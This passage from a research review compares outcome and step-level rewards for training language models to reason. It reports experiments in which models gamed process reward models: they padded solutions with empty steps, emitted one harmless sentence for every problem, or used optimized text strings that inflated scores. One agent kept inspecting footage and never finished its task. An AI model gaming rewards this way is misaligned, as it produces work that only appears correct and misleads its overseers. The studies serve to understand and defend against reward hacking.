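where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound chains succeed more often than flawed ones, then $\alpha > \beta$, and training makes sound chains more probable on average. Suppose 30% of the chains are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. The average advantages are then about +1.0 for sound chains and −0.4 for flawed ones.

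The theorem holds only on average, and in this example a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer gets the same advantage, +1.2, as a sound chain that reaches it. The conclusion also reverses if flawed reasoning succeeds more often than sound reasoning, as striking out the sixes would on the 16/64 problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome training can reinforce flawed reasoning in such cases. Their theorem covers only whether training pushes toward sound or flawed reasoning on the training problems. Other theorems compare how much data outcome and step labels require.

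### Measuring sound answers with CoT-Pass@K

To test the idea, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that K solutions drawn from the G solutions include no success. Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every right answer as a success. Suppose two of 64 solutions have the right answer and only one of them is sound. With K = 32, Pass@K is 75% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

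The solutions were too long and numerous for people to read, so the team used an eight-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. The model assessed each solution several times, and the team compared accepting a solution when any, most, or all of the verdicts were favorable. They also checked some verdicts by hand on the hardest problems.

The team compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained on outcome rewards. The base model caught up again under Pass@K, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier collections of problems, and it had none on a set with many physics problems, though all the training problems were mathematical.

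In a second training run, the share of correct-answer solutions with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those solutions. Outcome rewards can do little to fix these flaws, because the model learns nothing from a question once every attempt earns the same reward.

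### What the critics found

CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as the judge that checks the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used. They damaged 720 solutions with correct answers in controlled ways, such as changing a number in the middle of the reasoning or deleting the last quarter of it but keeping the answer.

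Neither edit changed the judges' acceptance rates much. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of those with a changed number, while the other two judges' rates stayed at 93% and 98%. Those two accepted far fewer solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but more when the same wrong number replaced the right one throughout the solution. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most of the wrong answers too. Since CoT-Pass@K already excludes wrong answers automatically, a judge that misses errors in the reasoning adds little.

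Wen and colleagues also supported their judge by showing that larger models agreed with it. Taşaltı and colleagues object that two judges may agree because both follow the final answer. Their audit also found that a judge sometimes reached its token limit before giving a verdict, so a solution could fail to win a majority even if no judge rejected it.

The audit does not refute the original result. A single wrong number in a long solution may not harm the argument, as with most of the false steps Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions. A judge could miss it and still detect that a base model had guessed. Across Qwen2.5 models, the generation Wen and colleagues studied, Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K differed by an average of 19.7 points, so judging made a difference. For newer models, the average difference was only 4.1 points. The smaller gap could mean that newer models reason more soundly,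 or that the judge misses their mistakes.

Researchers can read solutions themselves instead of using an automatic judge, but only for small samples. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that in a random sample inspected by hand, valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially when K was large. This is evidence against the idea that base models catch up mainly through lucky guesses.

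Some of the gains that Wen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues report may come from bringing out abilities the base model already had, rather than from what it learned through the outcome reward. Both groups ran their training experiments on Qwen2.5 models, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, lists evidence that even spurious rewards, which don't depend on correctness, improve Qwen2.5.

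### What developers disclose about step rewards

DeepSeek's account of training DeepSeek-R1 shows why the label "trained on outcomes" can be misleading. The correctness rewards depended only on the answer, but other rewards depended on the chain of thought. One rewarded keeping to a single language, and another came from a safety model applied to both the reasoning and the final response. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Readers therefore need to know what each reward measures and which part of the response it covers to tell whether a developer uses step-level rewards.

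*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) says that most training with verifiable rewards still doesn't directly supervise the chain of thought, because step labels are laborious to collect and reward models fail to keep up as the model's reasoning changes. This describes published research and doesn't establish which rewards Anthropic, Google or OpenAI used for their 2026 models.

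DeepSeek itself returned to grading the reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough.

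## The view that learned step rewards lower final accuracy

DeepSeek's developers cited reward hacking as a reason for dropping PRMs, but they published no figures. Other teams have since trained models against PRMs, and in several of these experiments the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell or stayed near zero. Some of the PRMs were good at choosing among finished solutions, so weak PRMs can't fully explain the results.

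### How a good ranking can become a bad reward

Suppose a PRM overrates one odd kind of wrong solution, which makes up one in a thousand of a model's attempts. When someone uses the PRM to choose among 64 solutions, the set will include one of this kind only about 6% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a batch of 8,192 solutions will contain about eight. Each earns a high reward, so the update makes such solutions more probable, and the next batch contains more. After enough updates, almost all of the model's solutions may be of this kind.

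The PRM usually stays fixed during this process, and its training data contained few solutions of this kind. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe this as a distribution shift, because the PRM has to judge text unlike its training data. They expect the worst errors on difficult problems, where the model's responses are most unusual. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models in general, shows a similar gap between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. A reward model's accuracy on the test predicted its performance in best-of-N selection well, but high accuracy was necessary, not sufficient, for good performance in reinforcement learning.

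### Solutions full of empty steps

An early demonstration came from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO and tested it on MATH. One run used only a verifiable reward for the final answer. Another run added the PRM's score for every step. If a solution has $K$ steps, $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

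$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,$$

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A correct solution with ten steps at 0.95 each earns 14.5. A wrong solution with sixteen such steps earns 15.2, and every further step adds to the total.

During training, the model soon learned to exploit this. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", without giving any pattern or formula. The PRM scored each of these above 0.9. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but they still raised the total, which reached 146.

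| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer + ORM | 30.6% |
| Final answer + PRM, after one pass through the questions | 11.2% |
| Final answer + rescaled PRM, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Final answer + rescaled PRM, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Final answer + PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer + PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
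| Final answer + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

With the plain PRM reward, accuracy fell to less than half of what the model had scored before any training. Rescaling the PRM's scores to a standard range only delayed the drop. The ORM made no difference, probably because it estimates what the answer check already measures exactly.

The PRM's high scores for empty steps partly reflected how Gao and colleagues had labelled its training data. They counted a step as correct if any of eight completions from it reached the right answer. A step like "Establish formula" does no harm to the completions, so it would usually be labelled correct. The problem came from adding up the scores, because a harmless step then added nearly as much to the total as a useful one.

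*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure outside mathematics. The model was learning to write critiques, and its process reward measured how closely they resembled human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques at great length, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop extra steps from paying. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero:

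$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 receives a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.3 receives −0.6. Adding steps can therefore lower the total reward but never raise it.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between that score and the next one:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

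The last step gets no process reward because the answer check already covers it. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the PRM scores the first three at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. PPO credits each step with all the rewards from that point on, so the second step doesn't get the most credit even though it has the largest Delta reward. The process rewards add up to 0.9 from the first step onward, 0.8 from the second and 0.3 from the third. Each step is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for the answer, and later padding can't increase that credit. Delta is easy to confuse with a reward for progress, which subtracts the score before a step instead of the one after it.

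Two simpler remedies are to divide the process reward by the number of steps or to subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Gao and colleagues padded solutions artificially and found that, under both remedies, some kinds of repetition could still earn a higher reward than the original solution.

The team then trained six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with Clip and Delta together. When the models always chose the most probable next word, five scored 0.2 to 0.9 points higher on MATH than with the answer reward alone, and the sixth scored 0.4 points lower. When they sampled words at random, all six scored higher, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Clip and Delta thus turned a large loss into a small gain, which counts against the view that PRM rewards must lower accuracy but gives developers only a modest reason to use those rewards.

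### Elaborate nonsense and one safe sentence

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the answer check to see what PRM scores alone would produce. They studied two families of open PRMs for mathematics. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success after each step, so the team used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen PRM, a seven-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues, looks for the first error, so the team used the lowest step score.

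The team first edited existing solutions. Rewording them or changing their length moved the average score by at most 0.04, which suggests that neither PRM is very sensitive to style in ordinary solutions. Edits that damaged the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in a question without changing the solution lowered the average score by 0.85 for the Qwen PRM and 0.45 for the seven-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.32 and 0.20, even though the solution did not answer that question. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's PRM as the better detector of such mismatches because many of its scores fell by about 0.8, but its average drop was smaller than Qwen's.

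Text can also be optimized directly to raise the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions, and it also raised scores on eight solutions to other problems. Connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus" often appeared in the optimized text. The larger Skywork PRM's scores were much harder to raise this way, and the search failed against the Qwen PRM.

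The Qwen PRM was nevertheless easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

Training against Skywork's PRM produced elaborate but wrong solutions, while training against the Qwen PRM produced the same single sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is high, and even a perfect checker of soundness would not reject it.

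To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the team reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing their mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording reduced it to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or about 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but almost all the answers were still wrong, so it can't reflect much better mathematics.

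This result also shows why tests on ordinary solutions can mislead. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's average score by only 0.02, while rewording solutions from the model trained against the smaller PRM lowered the smaller PRM's score by 0.17. The comparison is loose because the PRMs differ in size, but it fits the idea that training exposes PRM weaknesses that rarely matter in ordinary text.

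The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a PRM reward lowers accuracy. On an AIME set, 3–4% is about one problem. The model was also too weak for the task from the start, as DeepSeek's smaller models were. Because the study had no matched run that rewarded final answers, it can show only that the reward rose and accuracy did not.

### Editing solutions without training a model

Reinforcement learning runs are expensive and often don't reveal which weakness in the reward was exploited. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested for particular weaknesses by editing 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". They then counted the solutions whose scores rose by more than 10%.

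| PRM | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow's PRM looks the most robust, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness even before the edits (0.10, compared with about 0.4 for the other four). Reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.38 to 0.23, and restated steps lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.43 to 0.35. These drops matter more than the higher scores, because a PRM that raised the scores of right and wrong solutions equally would still rank them correctly.

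The effect of restated steps follows from simple arithmetic, since the team scored each solution by the average of its step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$ changes its score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

If four reasoning steps average 0.7, adding four restatements that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8. Padding therefore raises the average whenever it scores higher than the real reasoning, which is likely when that reasoning is difficult or wrong.

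A follow-up, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), looked for edits that made a correct answer wrong but still raised the Qwen PRM's score. On GSM8K problems, it found 44 such edits when step scores were averaged, with a largest gain of 0.29, but only one when the lowest step score was used. Padding cannot raise the lowest step score. However, scoring by the lowest step also rewarded the single safe sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, so it keeps padding from being rewarded but doesn't require the model to solve anything.

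Shihab and Afrin then retrained the PRM on the edits that had worked against it and attacked it again. The share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the PRM became slightly better at ranking solutions. The worst remaining attack gained about 0.2, down from 0.33. All the successful attacks in this channel were of one type, false answers followed by fluent "verification", so retraining may not protect against other types.

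Neither study trained a model to write solutions, so the results show which weaknesses exist but not which ones a model would learn to exploit. A model in training can also combine the tested edits or find new ones, so a PRM that passes these tests may still fail as a reward.

### An agent that kept working and didn't finish

Step rewards may be more useful in long tasks, where it is hard to tell from a single final score which of many actions helped. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this by training an agent to edit film trailers. The agent, a nine-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.5-9B, could inspect footage, analyze audio and run editing software over up to 100 turns. The four types of task were selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The last type, called Fine Cut, took the untrained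 agent 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

The outcome reward came from comparison with the released trailer, from a language model's judgment of the edit, or from both. For the process reward, another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave each turn +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for an error. The team averaged three such judgments and compared the result with the same turn in other attempts at the task. The advantage for a turn was then

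$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{process}}.$$

One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout its 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten and finished with the outcome reward alone. During the reduction, the weight at update $u$ was

$$\lambda = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3,$$

so halfway through it was already down to 0.0625.

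| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Runs cut off | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Outcome + process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome + process, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the agent used up its budget before finishing in 44.1% of runs. It inspected more images and reasoned at greater length, as the process reward was meant to encourage, but it kept gathering evidence instead of delivering a result. After update 30, the outcome reward began to fall while the process reward kept rising. One possible reason is that the scoring rules give +1 to a turn that uncovers new information and 0 to routine file operations, so the process reward may have favored inspecting more footage over writing the output file.

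Reducing the weight removed most of the damage. On the three shorter types of task, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On Fine Cut, the score was 45% higher than with outcome rewards alone. Even the fixed weight had helped there, despite the unfinished runs. Zhao and colleagues think this is because attempts at Fine Cut mix good and bad turns more than attempts at the other tasks do. In the untrained agent's attempts, the judge rated 17% of turns positive and 36% negative, but an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

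The evidence for the decaying weight is still limited. The team trained each version only once. They chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they started the new run from that run's model at update 20. The Fine Cut score covers only 26 test tasks, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did all the scoring. This model belongs to the same family as the process judge, so the two may share biases that people don't have.

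Ye and colleagues limit the PRM's influence in another way. They use it only to choose which solutions to train on, because they warn that adding PRM scores to the outcome reward can cause reward hacking. The model generates more solutions than it needs, and the filter keeps the correct ones with the highest average step scores. The reward still depends only on the answer, so a wrong solution earns no credit for a high PRM score. This improved both final accuracy and reasoning quality in their experiments, but the filter was far from precise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of those that another language model judged to be flawed, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random.

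### Whether a more accurate checker would be enough

Better checkers would fix only some of these failures. The Skywork PRM gave high scores to wrong reasoning, which a more accurate PRM would avoid. But the empty steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment and the safe sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' were mostly harmless, and the video agent's extra inspections may each have been reasonable. If steps are rewarded even when they don't help solve the problem, a checker could judge every such step correctly and still reward a model for never finishing.

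*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) came close to testing an exact checker. It trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, whose worked solutions list each calculation. A program compared the model's steps with these calculations and rewarded the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. With this process reward alone, the model answered 63.7% of problems correctly, compared with 53.8% with an outcome reward. The model had no learned PRM to fool, and useless steps lowered its reward by reducing the share that matched.

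The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking steps, since the process reward used full worked solutions and the outcome reward used only answers. The process-trained model's reasoning was also worse by some measures. According to the paper's results table, 22% of its solutions to 45 test questions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training, and their lengths were further from the reference length. The paper's abstract states the opposite on both points. A program that matches numbers can thus check calculations exactly but miss contradictions between them.

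Learned step rewards have also raised accuracy. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes a PRM for data-analysis agents. Training with its rewards gave 78.7% on one test and 64.8% on another, both higher than with outcome rewards alone. The model trained only on outcome rewards gave less varied responses over time, and its reward stopped rising after 200 updates, while the model trained with process rewards kept improving. The claim that learned step rewards lower accuracy is therefore too broad. It fits best where a fixed PRM rewards each step and training continues long after the useful gains have ended.

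*PRIME* (2026) used a much larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether the reasoning was consistent as well as whether the answer was right. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the gain to withholding rewards from lucky guesses. That explanation depends on how well the checker detects bad reasoning, and Taşaltı and colleagues' audit of judges showed that a strong language model is not necessarily good at this.

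## How much step labels teach that answers do not

Step labels can contain information that answers lack, such as the fact that cancelling the 6s in the 16/64 example is invalid. Researchers disagree about whether this information helps a model reach correct answers and how many training examples it saves. Estimates from recent theorems range from a modest saving to an exponential one, depending on assumptions about how the learner gets its data and what each step reveals.

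### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt $\tau$ has $T$ steps. At step $t$, the model is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and earns a reward. Process data gives the learner the reward for every step, while outcome data gives it only the total reward $R$, which is between 0 and 1.

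The learner can still estimate the step rewards. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose predicted totals come closest to the observed totals, by least squares:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) - R \right)^2.$$

It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of attempts and applies any learning method designed for process data.

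This works because different attempts share steps. Suppose every attempt has two steps. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and A and B lead to the same state.

| Attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.3 |
| A, then D | 0.6 |
| B, then C | 0.6 |
| B, then D | not observed |

Replacing C with D adds 0.3, and so does replacing A with B. The attempt with B and D must therefore total 0.9, which makes it the best of the four even though the learner has never seen it. The learner still doesn't know the reward for any single step. Rewards of 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.5 for D fit the table, but so do 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. This ambiguity is harmless because both versions give the same total for all four attempts.

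Other ambiguities would be harmful. If the data contained only A with C (0.3) and B with D (0.9), the total for A and D could be 0.6, 0.4 or many other values. The theorem rules this out by assuming that whoever produced the data chose each step based only on the current state. Given enough data, A and B then each occur with both C and D, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

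Theorem 1 bounds the remaining error. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing steps, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward it really earns. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average predicted by the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \ln(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions and the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. For each step, one divides the frequency with which the policy takes it by its frequency in the data, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If a policy always takes D and a quarter of the recorded attempts contain D, the ratio for D is 4. If no attempt contains D, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

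In the simplest version of the method, the data must cover every policy the learner might choose, because a badly estimated step could make a poor policy look best. In a more cautious version, which Jia and colleagues also analyze, the data only have to cover the best policy.

To keep the error bound fixed, $n$ must grow in proportion to $T^3$, so doubling the length of the solutions requires eight times as many attempts. That is a substantial increase, but researchers had feared exponential growth, because the obvious way to analyze outcome data compares the frequencies of whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose each of 20 steps has two options, chosen at random. Every option then occurs in half the attempts, so $C$ is at most 2, but any particular sequence of 20 choices occurs about once in a million attempts. Jia and colleagues proved that covering the single steps is enough. They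 concluded that if outcome training does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithm and not a lack of information.

This reassurance is weaker for language models, where the state is normally all the text so far. Two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state, so "D after A" and "D after B" count as separate steps, and the learner can no longer infer the missing total in the table. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in token-by-token training, covering every step then amounts to covering every whole solution. Standard guarantees for process data also depend on $C$, so step rewards still have no large advantage under the theorem. But both guarantees are too weak to be useful unless the learner can also assume that similar steps have similar rewards.

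The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome, but soundness labels do not. On the 16/64 problem, a reward function fitted to outcomes would give a high reward to striking out the 6s, since the answer is right. Least squares can therefore recover rewards that predict success, but not which steps are sound. Jia and colleagues' result on advantage functions, which measure how much better a step is than the policy's average, also concerns success rather than soundness.

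### When the model collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so what it has learned affects what it sees next. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these attempts, or episodes, a model needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward.

They first proved a near-equivalence between learning from totals and learning from step rewards. There is no fixed dataset here, so they replaced $C$ with a "coverability" coefficient, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy under consideration. If this coefficient is small and the candidate functions are rich enough to describe the task, a learner given only totals can succeed with a number of episodes proportional to $T^3/\varepsilon^2$, only about $T$ times as many as a comparable method with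 step rewards needs.

They then constructed a two-step task in which the difference is exponential. There is a hidden direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the model's first step is to pick a direction from a long list that includes the hidden one. Let $x$ be the similarity between the two, which is 1 if they are the same and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards for the two steps are

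$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + x + \max\left(x - \tfrac{2}{3},\, 0\right)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - x).$$

| Similarity to the hidden direction | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, every guess reveals how close it was, so the number of episodes needed grows only as $d^2$. The second reward cancels this information in the total, so every wrong guess earns the same 0.67. A learner that sees only totals has to try the directions more or less one by one, and the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with $d$. In 100 dimensions, the list can contain more than 600 million directions.

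The two results are compatible. No dataset can cover hundreds of millions of possible first steps well, so the coverability coefficient is huge in this task and the near-equivalence guarantees very little. Step rewards help because they reveal a simple pattern, similarity to the hidden direction, which a learner can use instead of trying every option.

The exact cancellation is contrived, but hard mathematics problems can have a similar effect when a model fails every attempt, because every attempt then gets the same outcome reward.

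Chen and colleagues also showed that the least-squares method can make a model that collects its own data keep choosing the worse option. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option C and 0.19 for option D. A false explanation is that the first step earns nothing, C earns 0.38 and D earns 0.39. Both explanations predict a total of 0.39 for D, so data from D alone can't distinguish them. If the model adopts the false one, it will rate D above C and never try C, which is the only way to discover the mistake.

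This can't happen when the recorded data include both options. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also avoids the problem, by choosing the reward function and the plan together and preferring explanations that predict a high total. The true explanation predicts 0.40 and the false one 0.39, so this preference favors trying C.

### The same rewards under different algorithms

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for Jia and colleagues' suspicion that algorithms cause the gap. They trained a very small language model to find paths from a given starting node to a given target in a network of 100 nodes. The outcome reward was 1 for a valid path to the target. The process reward was 1 for reaching the target, minus 1 for every move between unconnected nodes.

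One method tested was policy gradient, the basis of DeepSeek's recipe. With only the outcome reward, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. But the model gradually settled on a single path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually fell.

The other method was Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next step. Its accuracy fell almost to zero with the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues proved that once the estimates converge, they are equal for all next nodes except the target, so the model has no basis for choosing a route. Q-learning with the process reward recovered the structure of the network, kept a variety of valid paths and did better than policy gradient on new pairs.

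The outcome reward thus contained enough information to learn the training paths, but only one of the two algorithms could use it. When step rewards help in an experiment, the reason may therefore be a weakness in the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the answers. The process reward in this task was also exact because a program can look up whether two nodes are connected, whereas a PRM for ordinary reasoning has no such list to check steps against.

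### What a worked solution adds

A worked solution can teach more than a reward for each step, because it shows what the right steps are. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) introduces a measure of how much more a worked solution teaches than the answer alone.

The learner starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each is a method that produces a chain of thought and an answer for every problem, and one of them is correct. The learner sees the correct method's chains and answers for $m$ random problems, then picks any hypothesis that matches all of them. The final test scores only the answers.

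The danger is that a bad hypothesis matches all the examples by chance. Call a hypothesis bad if its answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of problems. For each bad hypothesis, let $q$ be the probability that both its chain and its answer match the correct ones on a random problem. The "CoT information" is

$$I_{\text{CoT}} = -\ln(\text{largest } q \text{ of any bad hypothesis}).$$

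The bound follows in a few steps. A bad hypothesis matches one example with probability at most $e^{-I_{\text{CoT}}}$, and $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-m I_{\text{CoT}}}$. There are fewer than $N$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them matches all the examples is at most $N e^{-m I_{\text{CoT}}}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

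$$m = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{I_{\text{CoT}}}.$$

If the learner sees only answers, a bad hypothesis matches each example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. The standard bound for that case has the same form, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $I_{\text{CoT}}$.

Suppose there are $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, and the learner accepts a 5% risk of ending up with an error rate above 1%. The numerator is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86. With answers alone, the bound is 16.86/0.01, or about 1,690 examples. If the CoT information is 0.2, the bound falls to 16.86/0.2, or about 84 examples. A value of 0.2 means that every bad hypothesis differs from the correct method, in its chain or its answer, on at least 18% of problems. Some of these hypotheses may give wrong answers on barely more than 1% of problems, so their mistakes are much easier to find in the chains.

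Both figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so the actual saving may not be exactly twentyfold. But the saving must be real if some hypothesis has an error rate just above 1%. That hypothesis alone has about a 5% chance of matching 298 answer-only examples, since $0.99^{298} \approx 0.05$, and about a 43% chance of matching 84.

The value of a chain depends on what it reveals about the method. If the chains have nothing to do with how the answers come about, $I_{\text{CoT}}$ is no larger than it would be for answers alone. If each chain states the whole method, one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues simulated two cases between these extremes:

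- **A state machine.** The machine reads a string of symbols, moves from one state to another after each symbol, and finally accepts or rejects the string. The chain lists the states it visits. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one example with a chain would be worth about 600 without, and the simulated saving was between a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
- **A repeated rule.** The program computes each new bit from the previous eight and repeats this 16 times. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the simulation gave about a fivefold one.

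In the state machine, most of the benefit came from the early part of the chain, and revealing more of it had diminishing returns.

In this theory, chains can't increase the number of examples needed as long as one of the hypotheses produces exactly the chains in the data, but they can if none does. Suppose some hypotheses always give the right answer but none ever reproduces a chain in the data. Every hypothesis then has a 100% error rate on chains, so minimizing this error doesn't favor the ones with right answers. A learner would do better to ignore the chains. A language model could be in a similar position if it can solve a problem in its own way but can't follow the human solution, which is close to DeepSeek's reason for not starting R1-Zero from human examples.

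### Longer chains

A longer chain has more hidden steps behind each answer, so one might expect learning from answers alone to be harder. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) worked out how much harder in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. In their model, an unknown rule takes the text so far and adds one token. Applying the rule $T$ times produces a chain, and the last token is the answer.

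When the learner sees the full chains, the number of examples it needs does not depend on their length, $T$. Earlier work had left open whether it might grow with the logarithm of $T$. The proof uses the fact that a chain of $T$ tokens contains $T$ examples of the same rule, one for each token.

When the learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs depends on the family of rules. As $T$ grows, that number may stay constant, rise in proportion to $T$, or follow almost any pattern in between. It can't rise faster than in proportion to $T$, apart from constant factors. Long reasoning is therefore not enough by itself to make step information valuable.

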